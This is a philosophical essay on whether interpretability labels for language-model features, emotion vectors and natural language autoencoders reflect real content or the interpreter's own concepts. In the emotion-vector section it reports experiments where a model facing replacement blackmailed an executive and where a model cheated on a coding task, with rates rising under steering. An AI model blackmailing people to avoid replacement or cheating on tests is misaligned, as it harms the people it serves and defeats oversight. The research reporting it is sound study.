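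Externalists would appeal to history. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers should adapt externalist theories of human language to AI by removing whatever is peculiar to humans. In Kripke's account of names, for instance, each speaker intends to use a name as earlier speakers did. An AI system might lack such intentions and still belong to a chain of uses that fixes what a name refers to. The different histories of text about the bridge and text about Zeus would then matter for features too.

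It is hard to decide which parts of the theory of human reference apply only to humans. The causal chain from the bridge may reach the feature if the intention to pass on a name is one of those parts, but it stops at the training text if reference always requires that intention. Goldstein and Levinstein report a more recent argument by Cappelen and Dever that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. That argument would show that the whole system has thoughts about the bridge, but not that this feature is one of those thoughts or refers to anything.

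### Theories of meaning drawn from features

Rhee thinks that reference is a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, corrections and uses that together pick out a thing, rather than the hook between one word and one thing that philosophers often describe. The name "Paris", for example, goes with the Louvre in one context and with Texas in another. People leave traces of these patterns in what they write, and training turns the traces into numerical relations. The bridge feature is one of Rhee's main pieces of evidence, because several ordinary tokens activate a single structure that can then steer the model's output. Rhee concludes that models have a limited, "machine-specific" kind of reference that derives from human practice.

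Some of this evidence is weaker than Rhee suggests. Rhee points out that after the model produces "Golden", "Gate" becomes very likely, and then "Bridge". But a program that only counted which words follow which would behave the same way. Rhee also holds that a profile must spread over many weights and activations, so a single feature could be only part of one. Nothing in the evidence shows that this part does the referring. The features also don't reveal the human practice that, in Rhee's account, would distinguish a bridge profile from a Zeus profile.

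Grindrod asks whether SAE features undermine holism, the view that a word means what it does because of its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit holism because they place words with similar meanings close together. But SAE features suggest that each meaning is a combination of basic parts, so that "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod answers that holism survives as long as the features are countable. Neither view explains reference, though. Grindrod acknowledges a worry that relations among words don't connect them with the world, and breaking "bridge" into features would leave us asking what the features refer to.

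*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* studies how models choose between verbs like "is" and "are". Its behaviourist framework treats the prompt as the stimulus and the next tokens as the response, and holds that features get their meaning from the causal chains connecting the two, not from a hidden object. This suits grammar, where the tokens themselves settle whether a verb is correct. It also reveals when what triggers a feature doesn't match what the feature does. The small model Pythia-70M marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb when researchers alter them, so some features that reliably indicate a plural have no effect on verb choice. But a chain from prompt to output can't reach the Golden Gate Bridge, because both of its ends are text. To connect a feature to the bridge, the framework relies on the ordinary meanings of the words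 in the prompt, which come from the people who speak the language.

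## Do interpreters read their own concepts into the model?

Theories that try to define content without an interpreter leave several candidates for what the bridge feature is about. A projection theorist can say that interpreters still settle on "the Golden Gate Bridge" because they look for a familiar idea that fits the passages, and the bridge is the first one that comes to mind. To support this, she can argue that the evidence fits many other labels equally well, and that interpreters only consider labels made from concepts people already have.

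### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit", then points at various animals and asks "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when she points at a rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, a second translator could fit the same answers equally well by translating the word as "undetached rabbit part", because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part, such as an ear.

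She might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If he says yes, the word seems to mean the whole rabbit. Quine replied that this assumes she has correctly translated "is the same as". If the phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the man's "yes" fits the other translation too.

Quine thought that if all the physical facts leave several translations open, no fact makes one of them right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves rival theories open in every science, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees, but two translators who accept the same theory can still translate the man differently.

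### Labels that pass the same tests

The bridge feature raises a similar problem, because the labels "the Golden Gate Bridge", "text about the Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco's emblem" fit nearly the same passages. Under all three, we would expect the model to keep mentioning the bridge if we clamped the feature at a high value. Further tests could distinguish between some of these labels.

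| Rival to "the Golden Gate Bridge" | Test that could separate the two |
|---|---|
| The words "Golden Gate Bridge" | Photographs, and descriptions that don't name the bridge |
| San Francisco's emblem | A story in which the city has a different emblem |
| Text about the Golden Gate Bridge | None, if the interpreter may relabel other features to match |
| An undetached part of the Golden Gate Bridge | None, for the same reason |

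To test whether the feature represents the bridge or San Francisco's emblem, researchers could write a story in which the city replaces the bridge with a cable car on its flag and letterhead. The feature should then fire on the cable car only if it represents the emblem. Researchers could also replace the feature with one for the Eiffel Tower and ask the model where the bridge is and what is on the letterhead. If only the answer about the letterhead changed, "San Francisco's emblem" would be the better label.

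The last two rows are different because of a general recipe that Quine gave for constructing rivals. Suppose that everything in the world has its own file, containing all that anyone has written about it, and let f(x) be the file on x. One interpreter gives two features the labels a, "the Golden Gate Bridge", and b, "San Francisco", and holds that later layers connect them by the relation R, "is in". Another interpreter labels the same features f(a) and f(b), and takes the relation to be R*, where

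R*(f(a), f(b)) is true exactly when R(a, b) is true.

R* holds between two files when the thing described in one is in the place described in the other. Whenever the first interpreter finds that the model has correctly placed the bridge in San Francisco, the second finds that it has correctly related two files. If the model puts the bridge in Oakland, both record a mistake. If researchers swap in the Eiffel Tower feature and the model answers "Paris", both interpreters predicted it. No experiment can favour either interpreter, because any result stated in one's terms can be translated into the other's. Quine called functions like f proxy functions, and they work as long as no two things share a file.

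So testing whether later layers use the feature to work out the bridge's length can't rule out the label "text about the bridge". An interpreter who prefers that label can also relabel the length feature as "length stated in the file".

But the argument applies equally to people, which is more than the projection theorist wants. If Quine is right, the meaning of the interpreter's own phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge" is as indeterminate as the feature's, so she can't be projecting a definite concept onto a model that lacks one. Some of Quine's critics, including Searle, find this absurd, because they think a speaker knows whether she means rabbits or rabbit parts. If they are right, something besides behaviour fixes what people mean, and the projection theorist can say that features don't have it. But her argument then depends on that further factor, and she has to say what it is.

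The translator's practical reason for choosing "rabbit" is more useful to the projection theorist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine thought that she translates with empathy, treating the speaker as a rational person who, like her, believes in rabbits rather than rabbit parts. She and the speaker have similar bodies and needs. An interpreter has less in common with a direction in activation space, so empathy is a weaker guide there. Empathy still has some basis, because a language model learns from text by people who talk about whole bridges, and a feature that helps predict such text is likely to divide things up as they do.

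### Concepts nobody has named

A label can only use concepts that the labeller has. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. He holds that showing that part of a network represents a concept requires evidence that the part carries information about the concept and that the network uses this information. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

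Freiesleben's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers. A classifier may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors often come from patterns that really predict the right answer on ordinary images, such as fine textures that people don't use. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones. He also cites the philosopher Florian Boge, who thinks that a network may develop a stand-in that supports the same inferences as a concept in some contexts but doesn't capture its meaning.

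Language models are more likely than image classifiers to learn human concepts, because the text they are trained on already reflects how people classify things, while a photograph of a panda doesn't depend on anyone having a word for texture. Freiesleben himself expects models that generate data to be more likely to represent concepts than models that only classify it. Still, training a model to predict the next token also rewards sensitivity to patterns that no writer had in mind, such as how often a certain punctuation mark follows a certain kind of name.

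The methods for finding concepts make the bias worse. In TCAV, a method for image classifiers, a researcher collects images that show a concept and images that don't, then trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets. The classifier's boundary gives a direction for the concept, and the researcher pushes activations along it to see whether the network's predictions change. If the concept is "basketball" and basketballs are the only orange things in the images, the direction may represent orange instead. People also can't use the method to find a concept they don't have, because someone must supply the examples.

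SAEs avoid part of this problem because training produces features before anyone names them. But people still search those features using their own lists of concepts. Chalmers mentions, for example, that just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have their own features in Claude 3 Sonnet. We can count the missing boroughs because we have a full list, but we have no such list of non-human concepts, so we can't say what share of them have features or how many a labeller has mistaken for something familiar.

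Labellers are not limited to existing words, however. They can use phrases, and they can gain new concepts. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. By his definition, a strange pattern becomes a human concept if researchers learn to recognise and discuss it. A pattern that nobody can learn to recognise would be a more serious problem. Chalmers allows that a system may have contents that neither our language nor the system's own can express, and thinks researchers may need new notation to record them, even imperfectly.

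### A list of 171 emotion words

A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows both how strong the worry about vocabulary is and how far experiments can answer it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with a list of 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, in which a character feels the emotion but the story never names it. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of each story. The vector for an emotion e is

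v_e = m_e − m

where m_e is the average for that emotion's stories and m is the average across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text.

Unlike with SAE features, the researchers in this study chose the words first and then computed a direction for each. The subtraction gives a direction for any word on the list, whether or not the model uses the category. If they had used the twelve signs of the zodiac, stories about Leos would probably have emphasized pride, and stories about Virgos tidiness. The "Leo" vector would then respond to proud characters in new stories, but we couldn't conclude that the model sorts people by star sign when it predicts what they will do.

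The relations among the vectors don't remove this doubt. The vectors vary most along a direction that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and another direction runs from low to high intensity, as in human psychology. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions along these directions correlate with the ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. But Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple model of word meanings might give similar results, and they treat theirs only as a sanity check.

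Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how well a simple model could identify the emotion in a story. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it, and represented each story by averaging the lists for its words, ignoring word order. The original stories were not public, so he used 709 stories about 12 emotions that an independent replication had generated with the same prompt. On held-out topics, the averages identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. Even vectors made from the emotion words alone, without any stories, reached 28% to 33%.

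The ban on naming the emotion therefore removed less than it seemed to. In the study's sample story for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. The story doesn't contain the word, but it contains many words that often occur near it. Barenholtz similarly found, with comments people wrote on Reddit, that removing every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym barely reduced how well the averages separated the emotions. Being able to read an emotion from activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has more than word associations.

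Barenholtz acknowledges that his method cannot address two other kinds of evidence in the study. One comes from prompts that differ only in a number. In one example, a user says he feels great and has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol. The higher dose, which is dangerous, raised the activation of the "terrified" vector in the model's later layers. The prompt's emotional vocabulary can't explain the difference, because it was the same at both doses.

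The other evidence comes from steering. Sofroniew and colleagues placed an early version of the model in a scenario where it is a company's assistant and learns from e-mails that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. They then steered the model by adding one vector at a time to its activations, scaled to a twentieth of the activations' average length.

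| Push | Share of trials with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

A direction that only made words like "urgent" more likely would not obviously have this effect. A coding task gives even clearer evidence. The model had to write a function that adds up a list faster than any honest solution can, and without steering it cheated in 30% of trials. When steered towards "desperate", it cheated in every trial, although its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Word associations may explain how researchers can read the emotion from the activations, but they don't explain why steering along the same direction changes what the model does.

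These results support the claim that the model uses the direction more clearly than the claim that "desperate" is the right name for it. In the Tylenol prompt, the user isn't terrified and says that he feels great. The English word "terrified" can describe an alarming situation or a frightened speaker, and the label is correct here only in the first sense. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for predicting the next stretch of text, not any character's lasting mood.

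Starting from a list of human words didn't prevent the researchers from finding a distinction that the list didn't contain. The model seems to have one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the emotion of the other person in the conversation. It uses the same two sets whichever character is speaking. English has no single word for "the other speaker's anger", but the researchers could describe it in a phrase and test for it.

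*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also reads the study as evidence of emotion concepts, not of "complete artificial emotions". A novelist can use the concept of desperation to decide what a character does next without being desperate herself. An interpreter who moves from "this direction represents desperation" to "the model is desperate" adds something that the steering results don't show. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings don't imply any subjective experience.

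### When interpretation is all there is

Interpretivists hold that what gives a state its content is that the best interpretation of the whole system assigns it that content. They therefore reject the projection theorist's assumption that a feature either has a content of its own or merely receives a description from outside.

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed this idea from Quine's translator. His interpreter observes which sentences a speaker accepts as true in which circumstances, and tries to work out what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. To do this, she has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, which Davidson called the principle of charity. If her interpretation made him wrong about nearly everything, she would have more reason to doubt it than to doubt him. Davidson accepted that several interpretations may do equally well, but he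 compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. On this account, the interpreter who talks about bridges and the one who talks about files disagree no more than two people who report the same temperature on different scales. An error arises only when someone mixes the schemes, for example by saying that the file about a bridge, rather than the bridge itself, is in San Francisco.

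Dennett's version explains what makes an interpretation better than a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of them, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, seem to travel diagonally across the grid. The grid contains only cells, but predicting where the gliders will go takes far less calculation than working out every cell.

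To apply this to labels, suppose that the bridge feature fires on 100 of a million tokens. Without a label, it takes about 1,470 bits to specify which 100, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. A reader with the label "Golden Gate Bridge" might expect the feature to fire on 120 tokens and be right about 90. We have to tell her which 30 to remove and which 10 she missed. If the label is "San Francisco landmark", she might expect 400 tokens, including all of the right ones, and we have to tell her which 100 to keep.

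| Label | Bits still needed to specify the firings |
|---|---|
| None | about 1,470 |
| San Francisco landmark | about 320 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | about 270 |

Both labels capture a real pattern, since each shortens the list by more than three quarters, not counting the few bits the label itself takes up. The narrower label does slightly better here, but a different sample could reverse the order. Dennett accepts that two interpreters may prefer different patterns, each with its own errors, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

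So interpretivism combines parts of the discovery and projection views. Interpreters can't choose which labels succeed, since "Norwegian cheese" would save nothing. But the saving also depends on the reader's knowledge, because "Golden Gate Bridge" is a short label only for a reader who already knows what the bridge is and can recognise text about it. Dennett's definition also allows real patterns that no person can describe briefly, so it doesn't make reality depend on human vocabulary.

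Interpretivism fits features less neatly than it fits people. Davidson and Dennett interpret whole agents, who accept sentences and pursue goals. A single feature accepts no sentences, so an interpretivist can't apply the principle of charity to it directly. They would have to interpret the model as a whole, then assign contents to its parts that explain how the model makes sense. The Texas and California features fit this approach well, because their labels explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The approach would assign no content to a feature that has a good label but no known role in such an explanation.

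### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan separates a scientific theory of a computation from the ordinary words we use to explain it. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision. According to Marr, cells early in the visual system perform a mathematical operation that picks out places on the retina where brightness changes sharply. We say that these cells detect the edges of objects because, in our surroundings, such changes usually come from edges. If the changes usually came from shadows instead, the cells would perform the same operation, but we would say that they detect shadows.

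Egan calls the talk of edges a gloss, not part of the computational theory. It can be true without any special physical relation between the cells and edges. But it isn't arbitrary, because it has to show how the computation helps the animal do something we want explained, such as avoiding obstacles.

For the bridge feature, the computational theory would describe its direction, what activates it and what later layers do with it. "Golden Gate Bridge" would be a gloss that connects this computation with something people care about, such as how the model answers questions about San Francisco. Egan and the projection theorist agree that the label is not a further part of the network, but they disagree about how much this matters. A gloss can be bad because it fails to explain the model's success, so an interpreter who offers one is not just describing herself.

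I think Egan's account is most convincing when researchers know what function the network computes. They nearly know this for the code feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that made the model add 1 and 2 when it should have multiplied them. The label "addition" explains the result, and we could also state the arithmetic without it. For most features, nobody has worked out the computation that the label is supposed to gloss. The label is then the only theory available, and the interpreter is much more likely to be supplying the meaning herself.

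### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretation to explain a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large or wanting to win a game. He calls this propositional interpretability. Naming the active concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the proposition, we would still need to know whether the system held it as a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

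Chalmers's long-term aim is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. SAEs could contribute a log of the features active at each token, and he sees it as an advantage that nobody has to choose the features in advance. But he thinks a model can't have a separate feature for every proposition, so researchers also need to find out how it combines concepts. He cites Feng and colleagues, who trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name goes with which country. Together, the probes could recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy.

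Chalmers starts from a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which is how to work out what a man, Karl, believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis's interpreter could use what happens inside Karl as well as his behaviour, whereas Davidson's could use only behaviour. For an AI system, Chalmers lets the interpreter use the system's algorithm, activations and history, along with the relevant facts about its surroundings.

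Besides the conditions on information and use, Chalmers says that a system's attitudes should fit together, so that it generally acts in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. He regards this as part of having beliefs and goals, so it should hold even for an AI whose psychology is otherwise unlike ours. He doesn't require a mind, because a thermostat can represent a temperature and have a target in the minimal sense he needs. When a state's content depends on the outside world, he suggests that an interpreter can often use a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

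*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that these constraints may not be enough. If Chalmers's project belongs to the tradition of Quine and Davidson, several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may satisfy every constraint equally well. The contents of a thought log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave only one set.

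Different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behavior. Suppose a chess program sacrifices its queen and wins. We could say that it wanted to win and expected the sacrifice to work, or that it wanted to lose and expected the sacrifice to fail. As long as we reverse the expectations we attribute to it every time, we can never rule out the second interpretation from its moves alone.

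Access to the program's internals helps here. If researchers can read its estimate of who is winning from its activations, and changing that estimate changes its moves as expected, they can't simply claim that it expects the opposite. With its beliefs more or less fixed, its moves are good evidence of its goals. An interpreter can still consistently redescribe everything, including the queen, in terms of files. But an engineer reading the log to find out whether a system intends harm doesn't need to settle whether its goals concern people or the files on people, as long as she interprets every entry the same way. She does need to distinguish goals from predictions, where the objection has less force.

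### Checks on the interpreter

Quine's argument concerns rival interpretations that no experiment can separate, but projection usually happens because an interpreter chooses a label that seems natural and never looks for evidence against it. Freiesleben thinks this confirmation bias is common in machine learning and asks researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

One way to do this is to write down what each rival label predicts before running the test. Take the vector that Sofroniew and colleagues call "desperate". "Urgent" is a reasonable alternative, and the two labels come apart in situations like these:

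| Situation in the prompt | "Desperate" predicts | "Urgent" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Good prospects, ten minutes left | Low activation | High activation |
| No good options, plenty of time | High activation | Low activation |
| No good options, ten minutes left | High activation | High activation |

The blackmail scenario often resembles the last row. In one transcript, the assistant notes that it has seven minutes before the restrictions on it begin, so both labels fit. The coding task is closer to the middle row, because no honest solution exists and the assistant can keep trying. The vector's activation rose as the assistant's attempts failed, which is some evidence for "desperate". Researchers who wanted to be sure would fix the prompts, the layer and any steering strength in advance, and report the strengths at which steering failed as well as those at which it worked.

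Sofroniew and colleagues also got results that someone working only from the words would probably not have predicted. Pushing the model towards "happy" or towards "sad" reduced blackmail. A moderate push towards "angry" increased it, but a stronger one made the assistant so furious that it exposed the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage. These results are good evidence against the crudest form of projection, because the interpreters' expectations clearly didn't produce them.

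Blind labelling tests how readily labellers find patterns that aren't there. Researchers could mix real features with decoys, each made of passages taken from 40 different features, and ask people or models to label both without knowing which is which. Suppose labellers give confident labels to 80 of 100 real features and 20 of 100 decoys. A confident label is then four times as likely for a real feature as for a decoy. If they instead gave confident labels to 60 decoys, it would be only 1.3 times as likely, and most of their confidence would come from their ability to find themes in almost any set of passages. Labellers should be free to answer "no clear pattern". Otherwise, they will give the nearest familiar name to a feature that nobody has the concepts to describe.

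Researchers should also test labels on new data, and the kind of new data matters. Barenholtz repeated an earlier experiment that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations on their names. On new places from familiar regions, the predictions from Llama-2-7B accounted for 88% of the variation. When he held out an entire continent at a time, they were worse than guessing the average location. An interpreter who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model has a map of the world. Barenholtz recommends that anyone who reads a property from activations also report how well static word vectors predict it for the same items. Words that don't describe location can still help to predict longitude. For example, the names of eastern places tend to have vectors that resemble those of British spellings such as "learnt".

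Sofroniew and colleagues rejected one of their own labels after a test of this kind. They wanted to know whether the model tracks a character's underlying mood even when the character hides it or is talking about something else. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions in dialogues written for the purpose. On new dialogues it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they searched ordinary documents for the passages that activated it most, they found little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, and did not claim to have found a representation of a lasting mood.

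## Does it help if the model supplies the label itself?

An explainer model that labels a feature usually sees only passages on which the feature fires, so it guesses from outside, as a human labeller would. If a language model could describe its own activations, no outside interpreter would choose the concepts. Researchers have tried this by training copies of a model to describe its activations, and by inserting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model what it detects.

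### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does the same job as an SAE but uses a passage of English in place of the list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

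1. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where its prompt would normally have a token, and writes four or five short snippets describing it.
2. The reconstructor sees only those snippets, and tries to output the original activation.

Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − R(z)‖², where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor builds from z. Through trial and error, the verbaliser becomes more likely to produce descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation well. The trained NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

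This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read ordinary texts and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations. Later training penalised it for drifting from this style. In early runs without the warm start, some texts became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

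Human categories still influence the descriptions, even though nobody labels the activations by hand. The verbaliser is a copy of a model trained on human writing, and its initial training in describing activations used another model's guesses.

### What a good reconstruction shows

In the announcement, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This is a weaker standard than it sounds. Let t be any reversible code, such as one that swaps "bridge" with "cheese" and "San Francisco" with "Norway". Suppose that the verbaliser V applies the code to everything it writes, and that the reconstructor R undoes the code before it starts work. Then

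R′(V′(h)) = R(t⁻¹(t(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

A pair of networks that called the Golden Gate Bridge a cheese could score as well as a pair that called it a bridge, because the rebuilt activation, and therefore the loss, would be the same.

There is good evidence that real NLAs don't use a private code of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French, and each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse. So the reconstructor must rely mostly on something that survives translation, which is close to what a human reader would call the text's meaning.

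But translating a false explanation into French doesn't make it true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish text that identifies an activation from text that says what the activation does. In their example, an explanation says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect's coat well enough for police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

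Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He, too, took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The score can also fail to reward a description that is true and informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, which we can picture as arrows of length 1 pointing north, south, east and west. With no description, a reconstructor that always guesses "east" has squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. Suppose a true description says that the arrow is horizontal. The reconstructor can now rule out two of the four arrows,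 but if it guesses "east" its errors are 0 and 4, and the average is still 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, so the verbaliser gets no reward for the information.

### Useful descriptions with false details

The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a direct test of how much the warm start matters. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One started from Claude's ordinary descriptions, and the other from related nonsense in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. Claude then judged how many of the finished NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text the model had been reading.

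| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reconstruction training | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Given a passage about a squat machine and a follow-up exercise, it described a book about exercise. It probably succeeded partly because both NLAs usually quoted the last few letters of the passage correctly. When the experimenters trained an NLA on only the part of each description that covers the last token, its reconstruction score still reached 0.67.

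Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can survive, because the reconstructor can learn from the variation.

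This was a small model with little training data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made true claims much more often. It was right in 64% of its claims about the theme of a text and 24% of its claims about details. But its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than those of the Qwen NLAs, so reconstruction scores are a poor guide to which NLA to believe.

Lek and colleagues found the same mixture of useful and false content in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. More than 75% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a judge that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. In one example, the source text gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly mentions an "actual full name" but gives it as Kristopher Ellis.

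When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their NLAs. They also found that deleting a true claim from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the trend was noisy. This is some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld would expect this if the reconstructor rewards wording that is close to the right region, whether or not it is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also identifies false claims whose wording the reconstruction depends on.

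All of these checks concern claims about the text, and rereading the text can't show what the model is doing with it.

### Editing the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used explanations to intervene. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbaliser's text referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and pushed the model's activation along the difference between the two outputs. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time.

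The push might only have favoured mouse-related words, so a second experiment is more informative. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanations to say that the formula penalised even numbers, then steered the model with the difference between the original and edited explanations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did under random pushes. A push towards words like "penalty" wouldn't produce an odd number unless later layers used it to decide how to answer.

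They call the state a latent belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it might instead represent the instructions, or be a disposition towards a certain answer, and that any of these would respond to the push in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and that they could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Still, editing the word made the kind of difference that its ordinary meaning predicts, and this is better evidence for the word than any reconstruction score.

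### Verbalisers as labellers of features

Independent researchers have posted experiments that use verbalisers to label SAE features. The simplest method is to give the verbaliser a feature's direction instead of an activation. The verbaliser often returns a sensible description, although it was trained only on whole activations.

One experimenter tried this across two models. He fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B's activations to Gemma-3-27B's, using 1,000 sentences, and applied it to 45 Qwen feature directions. Gemma's verbaliser described the mapped directions, and Qwen's own verbaliser described the originals. Because NLA texts all sound rather alike, he measured how similar Gemma's description of each feature was to Qwen's description of the same feature, then subtracted its average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. The difference would be about zero if Gemma's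 verbaliser had picked up nothing specific to the feature. It averaged 0.16, and 0.21 when he first blended each direction with a typical Gemma activation.

A verbaliser that has never been trained on Qwen can therefore recover something about what a Qwen feature does, which is hard to explain if the descriptions are pure invention. But some of the content changed, as when a feature for food preparation became one for preparing mushrooms. Qwen's verbaliser also supplied the reference answers, so the test can't reveal mistakes that both verbalisers make, and both probably learned to describe activations from the same kind of Claude-written summaries.

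Another experimenter took 40 features of Gemma-3-27B and gave an explainer model the verbaliser's descriptions of the activations instead of the passages. The resulting labels scored about as well as ordinary ones, but both sets scored close to chance, so their similarity shows little. For one feature, the ordinary label was about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods, and the new label was about online shop listings. The feature also fired on a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit, and neither label covers those texts.

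### Asking a model what it notices

A verbaliser is a separately trained copy of the model under study, which never reads the verbaliser's output. In concept injection, researchers question the model itself. They add a direction with a known label, such as one for the ocean, to its activations, then ask whether it notices anything unusual and, if so, what. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this method in 2025 to study introspective awareness. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, he found that models can sometimes report the content of the injected direction.

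If a model sometimes reports an unusual thought after an injection, how much that proves depends on how often it does so when nothing has been injected. Suppose it reports one in 30 of 100 trials with an injection. If it also reports one in 25 of 100 trials without an injection, most of its reports come from a tendency to answer yes. If it makes no such false reports, it can detect injections, though it misses most of them.

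A model can also name the right concept without reporting on its activations. Golden Gate Claude kept mentioning the bridge, even in a love story about a car, but that story wasn't a report on its activations. Strongly steering a model towards the ocean should make it more likely to write "ocean" whatever the question is. The informative part of its answer is the claim to have noticed something, especially if the model makes that claim before writing any word connected with the ocean. Once it has written "ocean", it can infer the rest from that word.

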